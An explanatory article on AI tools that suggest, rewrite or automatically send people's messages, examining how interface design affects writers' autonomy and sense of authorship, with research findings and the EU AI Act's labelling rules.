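# AI writing suggestions: autonomy, authorship and authenticity in people's own messages

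## The tools that suggest, revise and write messages

AI writing tools for messages comment on, complete, rewrite or compose what one person sends to another. They are built into email services, phone keyboards, workplace chat and specialised apps, and people use them for everything from two-word replies to messages ending a relationship. The message goes out under the sender's name, and the recipient usually cannot tell how much of the wording the sender chose.

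Researchers call this AI-mediated communication. Hancock, Naaman and Levy's *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020) defined it as communication between people in which a computational agent acts on behalf of one of them by modifying, augmenting or generating messages to achieve a communicative or interpersonal goal. Vannoy, Cadieux and Lyubomirsky's *Human 2.0?* (2026), a review of psychological research on AI, still uses much the same definition. The definition excludes chatting with a voice assistant, because the assistant represents no other person, and the algorithms that rank a news feed, because they affect what people read but don't change what anyone wrote. It includes advice. One of Hancock and colleagues' examples is Respondable, a program that advised email writers on how to strike the right tone with a boss.

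Hancock and colleagues classify these systems by dimensions that include magnitude and autonomy, which are useful for ordering the tools. Magnitude is the extent of the changes the AI makes, from correcting a spelling to writing a whole new message. Autonomy is how far the AI may act without the sender's supervision. This differs from the writer's autonomy, which means saying what one has judged for oneself to be worth saying.

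### How a language model produces the words

Most of the current tools run on a large language model, a program that developers train on vast amounts of text and then tune for tasks such as conversation and summarising. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word fragment) that might come next. The system picks one, usually from among the more probable, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If c is the text that the model starts from, the probability of a message w₁, w₂, … is

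P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c, w₁) × P(w₃ | c, w₁, w₂) × …

and so on to the last word.

For a completion, c is whatever the writer has typed so far, and the loop runs for only a few words. For a rewrite, c holds the whole draft plus an instruction such as "make this calm and neutral", and the model composes a new message from the first word rather than editing the draft. Much of the draft tends to reappear because including it in c makes its words more probable, but nothing in the procedure prevents the model from dropping facts or adding new ones.

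### From tone warnings to automatic replies

Suppose that a separated parent has just got a crying child indoors and types this to the other parent:

> You were 50 minutes late AGAIN. You are so selfish. Josie sat on the step with her bag until ten to six, crying. If you can't manage five o'clock, don't bother coming on Friday.

The draft and the outputs below are invented, but the outputs are based on what the tools do. The draft contains a factual complaint, an insult, some news about the child, and an ultimatum that the parent may or may not mean.

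The least intrusive kind of tool is a tone warning, which marks passages likely to cause trouble but doesn't reword them. In this message, it would probably mark "You are so selfish" and "don't bother coming on Friday". The parent has to work out what is wrong with them and whether to change anything. ToneMeter, in the co-parenting app OurFamilyWizard, works this way, and the rival app TalkingParents has introduced a Sentiment Scanner alongside its own writing help.

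Other tools respond with questions or feedback. *SpeakSoftly* (2026), a research prototype for couples, draws on Nonviolent Communication, a method in which people express feelings and needs instead of blame. Its instructions limit the language model to the "minimum necessary intervention". The model first classifies the message and intervenes only if it finds a personal judgement, a label, a command, an accusation, or sarcasm plainly meant to hurt. One of the sample phrases in those instructions is an accusation of selfishness, so the parent's draft would prompt an intervention. The response would begin with the feelings and unmet needs that may lie behind the message, perhaps alarm about Josie and a need to rely on an agreed time. Coram (2025), a British children's charity, describes a tool closer to this case, a Sounding-Board Bot that gives parents feedback on a drafted WhatsApp message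 to an ex-partner about childcare. The bot also suggests wording, so its feedback overlaps with rewriting.

An inline completion tool, such as Gmail's Smart Compose, suggests words while the parent is still typing, so it can affect sentences they haven't written yet. After "If you can't manage five o'clock," the words "please let me know in advance" might appear in faded text at the cursor. The parent can accept them with one key or dismiss them by typing on. The suggestion doesn't change the insult already on the screen, but it may keep the parent from writing the ultimatum.

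Reply buttons appear under an incoming message, so the user doesn't need to write a draft. If the other parent had written "Stuck in traffic, sorry", Gmail's Smart Reply might have offered "No problem!", "Thanks for letting me know" and "When will you be here?". Bullock (2017) announced the feature in *Save time with Smart Reply in Gmail*. It suggested three responses per email, and the user could send one at once or edit it first. Hancock and colleagues cite research on text messaging that found the suggestions overly positive, with "sounds great!" as the example, so an angry parent is unlikely to be offered a reply that expresses anger.

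Then there are tools that take a finished draft and return another. Inferse's *Wordtune in 2026* lists Wordtune as a rewriting assistant that works with Gmail, Outlook and Slack, shifts text between formal and casual tones, and lengthens or shortens sentences. OurFamilyWizard's Writing Assistant does something similar for co-parents. A calm rewrite of the draft might read:

> Pickup was 50 minutes late today, and Josie found the wait upsetting. Please let me know in advance if you are delayed. Can you confirm that five o'clock works for Friday?

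Most people would rather receive the revised version. But it drops the word "again", which removes the complaint that this keeps happening, and it turns a threat to cancel Friday into a request to confirm it. If the parent meant the threat, the revision has changed the message's meaning as well as its tone.

A drafting tool writes a whole message from the writer's stated aim. The parent might type "tell my ex the late pickups have to stop" into a chatbot or into ParagraphAI. *Paragraph AI Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*, a listing with checks from November 2026, describes ParagraphAI as an app, phone keyboard and browser extension that creates, fixes and answers messages in more than 40 languages. The model then determines everything the parent left open, such as whether the message mentions the crying, whether it proposes a remedy, and how cold it sounds. Its only information about the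 family is what the parent typed.

An automatic reply goes out without the sender reading it first. Hancock and colleagues listed auto-responses in Gmail and on mobile phones among the examples that existed in 2020, and expected later systems to handle scheduling, birthday wishes and even online-dating conversations with little or no supervision. Such a system would politely acknowledge the text about traffic while the parent is still standing at the window. This may prevent a quarrel, but the parent doesn't get to decide whether to have one. In a YouGov poll, 28% of Americans said they definitely or probably would let AI handle their phone calls and messages and reply for them without human oversight.

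The order is rough, because the amount of text a tool writes doesn't always match how autonomously it acts. A writer may prompt a tool for a three-paragraph draft, read it carefully and discard half of it, whereas an automatic reply as short as "OK, fine" goes out without anyone on the sender's side having read it.

### ToneMeter and Writing Assistant

OurFamilyWizard is an American app that separated parents use to exchange messages, calendars and expense claims. Nobody can edit or delete a message after sending it. Its ToneMeter began as a gauge that showed the parent one to four bars with a label. In *ToneMeter™ for Messaging*, OurFamilyWizard promised feedback on language that could come across as upsetting, humiliating or aggressive. The company later launched ToneMeter AI, which could also rewrite messages, using language models that it hosts on its own servers. It now offers the rewriting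 as Writing Assistant.

According to OurFamilyWizard's *How do I use Writing Assistant?*, the parent types a message and ToneMeter highlights phrases in red. The parent can then open Writing Assistant, read a suggested version, and choose among five tones: considerate, casual, neutral, direct or professional. Other buttons load more suggestions or switch back to the original. Pressing "Apply to Draft" replaces the parent's text with the suggestion. Nothing is sent until the parent presses "Send", and the parent can edit the text by hand at any point before then. As OurFamilyWizard's *ToneMeter & Writing Assistant* stresses, the parent may also ignore both tools and send the draft about Josie unchanged.

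According to OurFamilyWizard's *ToneMeter AI*, co-parents received a general notice during the test phase that the sender might be using the tool, but were not told when it was used. The company does not record whether a parent used Writing Assistant on a message, and keeps only the version that the parent sent.

In its launch announcement, OurFamilyWizard said that Writing Assistant helps parents communicate "without ever sacrificing their agency or autonomy", and pointed out that they can accept, edit or dismiss each rewrite. By the company's own figures, the tool helped to rewrite more than 10,000 messages for 2,500 parents over a six-month trial, or about four each, and 90% of trial users called the rewrites helpful. This is some evidence that parents like the rewrites but hardly any about autonomy, since a parent can find a rewrite helpful without having thought about what it changed.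 One satisfied user in the announcement reports often applying "the whole suggestion", which is as consistent with a quick glance as with careful agreement. The company also states that the tool doesn't change the writer's meaning or delete important details, but it can only aim for this, not guarantee it, because of how language models generate text.

No independent test of Writing Assistant seems to exist. The closest is a usability study, *Popular post-separation parenting smartphone apps* (Smyth, Payne and colleagues, 2023), which predates the AI rewrites. In 2022 the researchers had 30 Australian family mediators role-play hostile ex-couples on nine co-parenting apps, including OurFamilyWizard. They used mediators because they thought it unethical to expose separated parents to features that might do harm. Overall ratings for all nine apps fell between "poor" and "fair", and the researchers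 concluded that the apps had yet to be shown effective and safe in everyday use.

Australian National University's *Post-Separation Parenting App Information*, a guide for parents that grew out of the same project, describes the older ToneMeter as a passive feature that parents can easily ignore. It adds that the feature "may offer some false hope", because many mediators had wrongly thought that it blocks abusive messages. OurFamilyWizard has promoted its AI tool partly as a way to keep a clean record in case the parents return to court, but according to the guide, judicial officers tend to prefer reading parents' raw communication.

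### How common the help is

Surveys mostly count users, so the share of messages written with AI help is uncertain. In a July 2025 AP-NORC poll, about one-third of US adults said they used AI to help write emails, Newsday reported. Among adults under 30, the share was about half, according to AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption*. The numbers are probably higher now, because general use has grown quickly. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of Americans who never use AI for personal activities fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November, while the share who use it daily rose from 14% to 21%. In February 2026, 38% of employed adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they used chatbots for tasks at work, which presumably include a good deal of email.

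In 2017 Google reported that Smart Reply produced about 12% of replies in Inbox on mobile. Bullock gives the figure in those terms, as do Strope and Kurzweil (2017) in *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail*. Inbox was a separate app from Gmail, so the figure covers only replies sent from mobile devices in that one app. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) reports it as 12% of all messages sent through Gmail, or some 6.7 billion emails a day, which Google's statement does not support. The paper's own experiment gives a sounder number for a narrower setting. Pairs of online workers discussed a policy issue in a chat app that offered some of them Google's reply buttons, and the buttons accounted for 14.3% of the messages sent, on average.

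People also use AI for messages whose wording matters more than a routine email's. The artist Olivia Tai has invited passersby in several US cities to put their AI secrets in a box, and ABC News quoted some of the slips in *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026). One person had used AI for a breakup text, and another for a letter to a girlfriend's grandmother on her 80th birthday.

Such messages, like the one about the late pickup, raise three questions. Is the text still the writer's when a model has chosen most of the words? Is the judgement still the writer's, or did the app remove the threat about Friday without the parent deciding to withdraw it? Will the other parent believe a calm message, knowing that the app can make anyone sound calm?

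## What separates a suggestion from a replacement

A suggestion is wording or advice that changes the message only if the writer acts on it. A replacement is AI text that takes the place of the writer's draft, by default or with a single click. Many tools fit both definitions. In OurFamilyWizard's Writing Assistant, for example, the AI's text is a suggestion until the parent presses "Apply to Draft", and then it becomes a replacement. How much control the writer keeps therefore depends on details of the interface. Six questions cover most of these details, and two invented apps show how much the answers can differ.

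In the margin-note app, the separated parent finishes the message about the late pickup and presses "Check". A note beside "You are so selfish" warns that the line may read as an insult and suggests "I was worried" instead. The app does not change the draft. The parent replaces the insult with "I had no idea where you were" and sends the rest unchanged, including "AGAIN" and the threat about Friday.

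When the parent stops typing for two seconds, the auto-rewrite app replaces the draft in the message box with a calm version that leaves out "again" and the threat about Friday. Pressing "Send" sends the calm version. To get the draft back, the parent must open a menu, choose "Restore original" and click past a warning that the message could cause conflict.

| Test | Margin-note app | Auto-rewrite app |
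|---|---|---|
| Who starts the help? | The parent, by pressing "Check" | The app, after a two-second pause |
| How much text does it offer? | A phrase | A whole message |
| What happens if the parent does nothing? | The draft stays in the box | The rewrite stays in the box |
| What does refusing cost? | Nothing | A menu, a choice and a warning |
| Does the original draft stay visible? | Yes | No |
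| Who produces the final words? | The parent | The model |

The most decisive test is what happens if the writer does nothing, because that determines whose text goes out when the writer is tired, rushed or not paying attention. Another test is how much effort it takes to refuse, which shows whether the writer has a real choice. If accepting takes one click and refusing takes four, the writer is free to refuse only in a rather formal sense.

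Visibility matters because people can't judge a change they can't see. A parent who has both versions side by side may well notice that "again" has gone, but the missing word is easy to overlook when a fluent paragraph has already replaced the draft. The amount of text matters too, because a longer passage takes more checking and leaves less of the writer's own plan in place. Who starts the help affects when it arrives. A parent who presses "Check" at the end has already worked out what to say, whereas a completion at the cursor appears before the parent has finished the sentence.

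Who produces the final words matters most for authorship and voice. But this criterion can be misleading on its own, because a writer can type out a model's sentence by hand, and some designs require writers to do so.

Most real products fall between the two invented apps. Gmail's Smart Compose and Smart Reply offer suggestions automatically, while the parent has to open Writing Assistant, but none of the three changes the writer's text by default. They differ mainly in how much of the writing the user hands over by accepting a suggestion, which is a few words with Smart Compose and a whole message with the other two.

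### Sentences or whole messages

*Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (Fu, Newman and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a tool offers more text at once. The participants were 120 people in the United States who had listed politics as a hobby. Each played a staff member in a legislator's office and answered three emails from constituents on topics such as health insurance and climate change.

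Forty participants replied to a constituent's letter without AI help. Another 40 could type "@" to open a menu of five short suggestions, which either answered a sentence they had highlighted in the letter or continued their own text. The remaining 40 could press "Generate", which loaded a full reply that they could edit. All the suggestions came from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that predates ChatGPT. Another 1,000 people rated how helpful and reasonable the replies were.

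| Average result | No AI | Sentence suggestions | Full drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes for all three emails | 16.4 | 15.8 | 8.5 |
| Share of the final text that came from AI | none | 51% | 76% |
| Words per reply | 116 | 91 | 88 |
| Readers' rating, from 0 to 1 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

People with full drafts finished in about half the time and were more satisfied with the help. They left the draft unchanged in 31 of their 120 replies (26%) and threw it away to write their own in only two. People with sentence suggestions asked for between six and seven per email and accepted about half. They felt more strongly that they had written the emails, whereas those with full drafts tended to think they had played a smaller part.

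The sentence menu saved hardly any time, apparently because people took so long to choose from it. Excluding the time spent choosing, the average falls to 11.9 minutes, but the difference from unaided writing still missed the researchers' threshold for statistical significance.

The result fits the idea that people feel less like authors when a tool writes more, but the two interfaces differed in more than length. A full draft appeared in the editor and stayed there unless the participant deleted it, while a short suggestion entered the text only if the participant selected it. This difference in defaults may have contributed as much as the number of words to the weaker feeling of having written the emails.

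The menu was also limited technically, because GPT-3 received only the last 30 word fragments before the cursor and could write no more than 20. Fu and colleagues think these limits come with the task and would persist with a better model. They are probably too pessimistic about context, since a current tool can give the model the entire letter and the entire draft while requesting only one sentence. The gap in quality should therefore be smaller today, but people still need about as much time to read five options and choose one.

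Later work mostly supports the finding about ownership but is less clear about satisfaction. In *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*, Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues (2025) reviewed 109 papers on AI-assisted writing and report that longer suggestions go with a weaker sense of owning the text. Their evidence includes the constituent experiment, so it is not wholly independent support. They also cite work by Dhillon and colleagues in which longer completions made writers less satisfied by undermining their independence, the opposite of what happened with the constituent emails. The difference may lie in the task. People answering strangers on behalf of an imaginary politician have less reason to mind a machine doing most of the writing than a parent writing about their own child does.

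### Ways of refusing

Reza and colleagues also interviewed 15 writers, among them academics, a novelist and a hobbyist who writes fantasy. All of them wanted the final say, whatever the stakes, and they insisted on being able to accept, reject or modify AI wording. They felt that a tool encroached on their ownership when it inserted or overwrote text directly. The novelist would not mind suggestions, because they would feel like a "pop-up window" beside the work. Another writer said ownership lay in the "moment of decision", when a writer considers the AI's suggestion and chooses whether to take it.

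They were more relaxed about routine email. One would give the AI "almost all the work" on a message that didn't matter much. Another happily let Gmail finish emails with "Yours sincerely", but noticed the irony of pressing Tab to write it: "You're not being sincere." These are stated preferences from a small group who care more than most about prose, and people who tell an interviewer they want the final say may still accept a rewrite with little scrutiny when they're busy. But their answers suggest that a single level of help will not suit all of one person's messages.

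The easiest way to refuse an inline completion is to keep typing, which takes no extra action. A dismiss key such as Escape adds one keystroke, and clicking a button takes more effort. Yin, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *It Felt a Bit Eerie*, built an editor in which an AI agent strikes out a phrase the writer wrote, inserts its own version after it, and leaves the writer to click "accept" or "reject" in a side panel. The edit is still a suggestion, but until the writer responds, their own words appear crossed out, as if the AI's version were already the correct one. A tool could offer the same edit without the strikethrough.

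A designer can also make the tool wait until the writer asks. Yin and colleagues had 48 people write with one of three versions of their editor. In one, the agent made suggestions only on request; in the others, it made them while the person was typing. People who received unrequested suggestions felt more efficient, but they also felt distracted, kept watching for changes, and let the suggestions influence what they were writing. Giving the agent a visible cursor helped people understand what it was doing but made some feel watched.

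A tone warning for an angry message only helps if it appears without being requested, because a parent who has just typed "You are so selfish" is not in the mood to press "Check". One compromise is to flag the phrase automatically but show alternative wording only if the parent asks for it. This keeps the interruption small and avoids giving the parent a finished rewrite they never wanted.

An on/off switch lets people refuse suggestions once instead of repeatedly. The writers Reza and colleagues interviewed wanted to be able to switch the whole tool off while concentrating. The novelist also wanted finer control, such as stopping a tool from correcting deliberate comma splices without losing its other functions. None of the systems in the 109 papers let people switch the AI off during normal use, although many responded only when the user started an exchange. In a co-parenting app, separate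 switches might let a parent keep spelling correction and turn off advice about tone. The default matters too, because if tone rewriting starts switched on and the switch is deep in a settings menu, only people who look for the switch will benefit from it.

Offering several alternatives gives writers something to compare, but choosing takes time. In the constituent experiment, choosing from the menu took nearly four minutes over three emails, and some people found the options too alike; one complained that most began with "I agree!" Choosing among a model's wordings is also different from choosing whether to use any of them. If five calm rewrites of the pickup message all dropped the ultimatum, the parent would have no way to keep it. Alternatives help more when they differ in substance (one keeps the threat about Friday, another turns it into a request) and when they include "keep my version."

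Finally, a tool should not keep suggesting wording that the writer has rejected. Developers have to build this in, because a language model has no record of a refusal unless the tool supplies one. If the parent dismisses "please let me know in advance" and changes nothing, the next request starts from the same text, and the model is just as likely to suggest the same phrase. The tool has to store the refusal, then either filter the phrase out or instruct the model to avoid it. A filter that looks for exact matches would still let through "tell me ahead of time", so the tool must compare meanings as well. A sensible rule would withhold the suggestion until the writer changes the passage or asks again. Neither Fu and colleagues nor Reza and colleagues examined how much this matters to writers, and it deserves a test, since it would be easy to add to existing products.

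### What people decline and what they absorb

Writers can ignore suggestions when they have a reason to. In *Nonslop*, Edwards and Togelius (2026) built a browser game in which using an AI's words breaks the rules. Players answered short prompts while a small language model suggested the next word. In easy mode, using a suggested word set off screen effects and added to a visible tally. In hard mode, the game blocked the word and players had to find another. Of the 214 texts written by 74 players, 73.8% contained no attempt to use a suggested word.

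Players made 0.79 attempts per text when the prompt called for an explanation, 0.22 when it was personal and 0.12 when it was creative. Edwards and Togelius suggest that people accept so much AI text in commercial tools partly because the interfaces make accepting it normal and rewarding, and less because they prefer it.

That may be true, but the game is weak evidence for it. Nobody played a version without penalties, so we can't tell how many of these players would have accepted the words under ordinary conditions. The model was also tiny by current standards, which must have made its suggestions easier to resist. And the game seems to have counted any match between a typed word and a suggestion, including words the player was about to type anyway. Explanations may have scored highest because their vocabulary is easier to predict. The researchers call the results indicative. The game does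 show that people can write without trouble while ignoring suggestions on the screen, at least for a few lines at a time.

An AI suggestion can influence people's writing even when they don't copy its wording. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had 47 people read a short story by O. Henry and complete two writing tasks, one with an AI suggestion and one without. In the analytical task the suggestion was a full answer, and in the creative task it was an outline in bullet points. To separate influence from the resemblance between any two texts about the same story, the researchers compared the AI text for each task with every response, including those by people who had not seen it.

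One of their measures, Jaccard similarity, captures overlap in vocabulary:

J = (distinct words that appear in both texts) ÷ (distinct words that appear in either text)

In the analytical task, the shared part of the vocabulary averaged about 10% (J = 0.104) for people who had not seen the AI's answer and about 13% (J = 0.128) for those who had. Agreement in emotional tone, on a separate scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.070 to 0.147. With the outline, only agreement in tone rose reliably, from 0.011 to 0.036.

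These shifts are modest and far from wholesale copying. Of the 37 people who said they had used the suggestion, 22 described taking direction from it and only 10 mentioned wording or paraphrase. Yet 28 of the 47 thought they would have answered differently without it.

Outlines plausibly influence writers less than finished text does, but Welzel and Vincent gave full answers only for analysis and outlines only for creative writing, so the kind of task could explain the difference. They also tested several related measures and present the results as exploratory. The most important finding for messages is that people's writing can move towards a text they have only read.

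### Three hard cases

A careless user can turn a well-designed suggestion into a replacement. Suppose a tool shows the calm rewrite beside the parent's draft, and the parent presses "Accept" without reading it. The draft was visible, the parent could easily have refused the rewrite, and nothing would have changed without a click. But the parent didn't decide to withdraw the threat about Friday, any more than if the auto-rewrite app had removed it. The six tests don't cover this case because they only describe what an interface allows.

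Usage records can identify the clearest cases, such as a 31-word rewrite accepted in half a second, because nobody can compare it with a draft that quickly, but they can't settle the rest. Of the 31 constituent emails sent unedited, people may have read some closely and agreed with them, and barely read others. A click on "Accept" looks the same in both cases, so on its own it is poor evidence of a decision.

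The opposite problem arises when the parent rejects the rewrite but, after reading it, finds their own message crude. They delete the insult and soften the ultimatum themselves. The rewrite was a suggestion on every test, and the parent typed every word of the final message. But reading the rewrite still changed what they wrote, much as Welzel and Vincent's participants drifted towards an answer they had not copied.

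This seems acceptable in itself. A friend's advice works the same way, and the parent had the chance to think about whether the threat was wise. But reading a rewrite can affect the writer's thinking even if they reject it, so "no effect unless the writer acts" is true only of the text. A tool can limit this effect by flagging a phrase first and showing full wording only after a second click.

The third case is a rewrite with a "Skip" button that comes back after every pause in typing. Each refusal costs a second, so the tool passes the test of refusal cost if one looks at a single prompt. Over a whole message the costs add up, and they fall only on the person who refuses, because accepting once makes the prompts stop. Suppose that the chance of giving in to any one prompt is p, and that it stays the same each time. The chance of giving in at least once over n prompts is then

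1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a writer has a 10% chance of accepting a prompt at each pause, the chance of accepting at least one over ten pauses is about 65%. This is only an illustration, since real people may become more or less resistant with repetition, but it shows how a prompt that most people would refuse once can still be accepted by most people if it is repeated. A fair measure of the burden of refusing counts every prompt in the message. By that measure, a button that reappears at each pause pushes the writer towards a replacement, however polite each prompt is.

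### The line in European law

The European Union's AI Act draws a somewhat similar line. Article 50(2) requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output as artificially generated or manipulated, in a form that software can detect. It exempts systems to the extent that they only assist with "standard editing" or make no substantial change to what the user put in or to its meaning.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define standard editing as preparing existing content for publication or distribution, for instance with small edits to grammar, readability and format. Material changes that affect the text's "meaning, style or intent" go beyond standard editing. Summaries must be marked, as must rewriting that changes "style, structure and meaning" beyond minor correction, but spellchecking,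 minor polishing and translation are exempt. If one tool does both kinds of work, the exemption covers only the minor edits.

The calm version of the pickup message would almost certainly need a mark, because it drops a complaint and turns a threat into a request. It is less clear whether a rewrite that changed only the tone would need one. The general definition uses "or", so a material change of style alone would be enough, but the example uses "and", which suggests that the meaning must change too. Many message tools are sold mainly for tone rewriting, so the difference could matter a good deal to their makers.

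Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December to meet the marking duty, so the duty now covers both old and new tools (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Providers that breach it risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. The Commission has adopted the guidelines and published translations (European Commission, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*, 2026), but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

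The exemption depends on how much a system changes the text, not on who decided on the change. A corrector that silently fixes spelling as the parent types is a replacement by default but needs no mark, whereas a full rewrite that the parent requests, compares with the draft and approves line by line is not exempt. This fits the law's purpose of helping people recognise AI-generated content, but it makes Article 50(2) a poor guide to whether the writer was in charge. The article also doesn't oblige the parent to tell anyone, because the marking duty falls on the provider. The Act exempts individuals from users' duties when they act in a purely personal capacity.

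Article 50(1) requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission makes an exception for replies that humans have "properly reviewed and sent", but says the "mere possibility" of human review is not enough. An AI agent that answered the other parent's text about traffic on its own would therefore have to identify itself as AI. The same would probably apply to an app that showed the reply for ten seconds and then sent it unless the parent using it objected.

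## Authorship and the feeling that a text is one's own

Suppose the separated parent applies the calm rewrite of the message about the late pickup and presses "Send". Whether the message is the parent's own depends on which of four things "own" means. It could mean that the parent wrote it, but the model composed most of the sentences. It could mean that the parent feels it is theirs. One parent might read the rewrite and think "yes, that's what I meant", while another might feel that a stranger was speaking for them. It could mean that the parent claims it publicly, which they do by sending it under their name without mentioning a model. Or it could mean that the parent has to answer for it, which they also do. If the other parent confirms five o'clock on Friday, the sender can't refuse to hand Josie over on the grounds that an app suggested the question.

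People treat the four as one because they usually coincide. Someone who types a text to a friend has written it, feels that it is theirs, signs it and stands by it. Ghostwriting separates them, since a politician claims and answers for a speech that someone else wrote. Academic publishing tries to keep them together. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) cites the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which require an author to contribute significantly to the work, draft or critically revise the text, approve the final version and take responsibility for all of it. A language model can draft and revise but can't take responsibility. The parent who presses "Apply to Draft", by contrast, approves and answers for a text they didn't draft.

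### Where the feeling comes from

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine", whether or not one legally owns it. The idea began in research on organisations. *Vibe Interventions* (2026), a study of personalised AI help with behaviour change, lists three ways the feeling can develop: feeling in control of the thing, knowing it intimately, and investing oneself in it.

The parent's angry draft has all three. The parent chose every word, knows why "AGAIN" is in capitals, and spent a bad hour writing it. The parent still has control over the calm rewrite, in the sense that they can edit or discard it, but they know it only from reading it once, and their only effort was a click.

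If this account is right, accept and reject buttons protect only control, one of the three routes to ownership. Writers still need to read the text carefully to know it well, and they invest themselves in it through the effort that the tool is supposed to save. Even a tool that leaves every decision to the writer would therefore probably cause some loss of ownership.

Researchers measure the feeling with rating scales, and the scales differ enough to matter. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, asked writers to rate four things from 1 to 7 and took the average:

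ownership score = (ownership of the content + responsibility for the text + personal connection + emotional connection) ÷ 4

The score averages how much people feel a text is their own and how responsible they feel for it. Someone may feel no emotional connection to an email about parking permits but still feel fully responsible for it, and the average doesn't show that difference.

Draxler and colleagues instead had participants answer "To whom should this text belong?" on a slider from −50 ("me") to +50 ("AI"). Because the question uses the word "should", participants could answer with a judgment about who deserves the text as easily as with a report of what they felt. On a single slider, any ownership that writers give to the AI also comes off their own share. Participants used separate sliders to rate who had controlled the content and who had taken the lead. A score on one of these instruments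 can't be converted into a score on another, but the direction of the results can be compared.

### The postcards nobody credited to the AI

Draxler and colleagues wanted to know whether people who don't feel that a text is theirs will say so in public. In July 2022 they had 30 native English speakers produce four postcards to a friend, as if from a trip to New York, and upload them to a blog-style website. Each participant made one postcard in each of four ways:

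- writing it unaided, in 100 to 200 words
- changing up to 30 words of a postcard by GPT-3
- choosing one of three GPT-3 postcards
- taking a single GPT-3 postcard as it came

The upload form had a blank field for the author, where people could enter anything.

Participants mostly judged that the AI postcards should belong to the AI. But only seven of the 30 mentioned AI in the author field for the postcard they had edited, six for the one they had chosen, and seven for the one they had simply received. Most of the others entered their own names. The researchers call this the AI ghostwriter effect.

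People felt more in control when they could change 30 words of an AI postcard than when they could only choose or accept one, but their views on whom the postcard should belong to did not differ reliably between these three conditions. Across all the postcards, ten more points of felt control went with about two more points of felt ownership, a real but weak link. With 30 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from editing.

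For the second experiment, in December 2022, the researchers recruited 107 people and analysed the answers of the 96 who completed it correctly. They gave each participant two finished postcards and said that an AI had written one and a human ghostwriter called Sasha had written the other, but GPT-3 had written both. This time participants picked the author from a list that included "AI", "GPT-3", "Sasha", "Human" and their own name.

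With the options in front of them, 71 of the 96 (74%) credited the AI, and 79 (82%) credited the human ghostwriter. Draxler and colleagues report that people credited the AI significantly less often, but their figures don't fit together. The test they name compares the people who credited only the AI with those who credited only the human:

χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

The two totals differ by eight people, so b − c is 8, b + c is at least 8, and the result can't exceed 8, yet the paper reports 31.9. People may still exploit a machine's work more readily than a person's, but these counts are only weak evidence of that.

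The jump from about a fifth of participants to nearly three quarters is more striking. The experiments differed in other ways, including that ChatGPT came out between them, but the list is the obvious explanation, since people could see from it that crediting an AI was normal. Ordinary texts and emails give people even less of a prompt than the blank field did, because they have no author field, only the sender's name, which the software fills in.

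Even in the second experiment, people's feelings about who owned the postcard only weakly predicted whom they named as an author. The correlation between feeling that the postcard belonged to the AI and naming the AI as an author was 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match. For Sasha, it was 0.26. So we can infer little from the name on a message about whether the sender feels it is theirs.

Signing a message without mentioning the AI's help need not be dishonest. Some participants regarded the AI as a tool that needed no more credit than Word. One thought it was enough that the person "reviews the text before it is sent". On that view a signature means "I approve this", as it does under the printed verse in a birthday card. One participant had a less comfortable reason for keeping quiet, expecting that people would "feel offended" to learn that the sender couldn't be bothered to write. That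 is a reason to keep quiet because the reader would take the signature to mean more than approval.

The postcards described imaginary trips and were never sent to friends. Draxler and colleagues expect that these low stakes made people more willing to credit the AI. If so, people leave the AI uncredited more often in real messages, where admitting that it helped might have drawbacks for the sender.

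### One sentence at a time, and only on request

Postcards written entirely by GPT-3 replace a person's own writing, or nearly do, so it is not very surprising that people didn't feel they owned them. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues is more informative about suggestions, because their editor intruded about as little as a tool that supplies wording can. It did nothing until the writer pressed a button, and then it showed one sentence, at most 30 word fragments long, in light grey at the cursor. The writer could press Tab to accept the text up to the next punctuation mark, or ignore it and keep typing. Accepted words turned black and could still be edited.

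In autumn 2025 the researchers recruited university-educated adults in the United States, Britain and Canada. They excluded incomplete and implausibly fast sessions, which left 176 of the 189 people who started. Each participant wrote three texts of at least 200 words, in varying order. One was an email proposing a business partnership, written without AI. Another was a proposal for a product feature, written with an "Ask AI" button available. The third was a cover letter, with an "Ask Emma" button for a "style and tone" coach. All the suggestions came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024.

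| Difference from the unassisted email | Proposal with "Ask AI" | Cover letter with "Ask Emma" |
|---|---|---|
| Felt ownership (1 to 7) | −1.03 | −0.85 |
| Felt workload (1 to 7) | −0.88 | −0.91 |
| Rated quality (1 to 7) | −0.28 | −0.18, not statistically reliable |
| Share of the final text from AI | 31% | 28% |

Writers' sense of ownership fell by about a point even though nobody had to see a suggestion, let alone take one. The editor's help is closer to a suggestion than a replacement in most respects. The writer chooses when to get help, the amount is small, doing nothing leaves the draft unchanged, refusing takes no effort, and the draft stays in view. The help resembles a replacement only in that the model produces the words. That seems to have been enough to reduce ownership, at least once people let the model produce nearly a third of the words.

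People probably felt less ownership with AI because they had put less work into the text. They made roughly half as many edits with AI as without and reported less effort, although they did not finish reliably faster. On average, they were also more satisfied with what they had written, even though they felt less ownership of it. A company that asks its users only whether they like the result would therefore not detect the loss of ownership.

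People felt less ownership of the assisted texts but still leaned towards calling them their own. Average ownership stayed above the midpoint of the scale in every subgroup.

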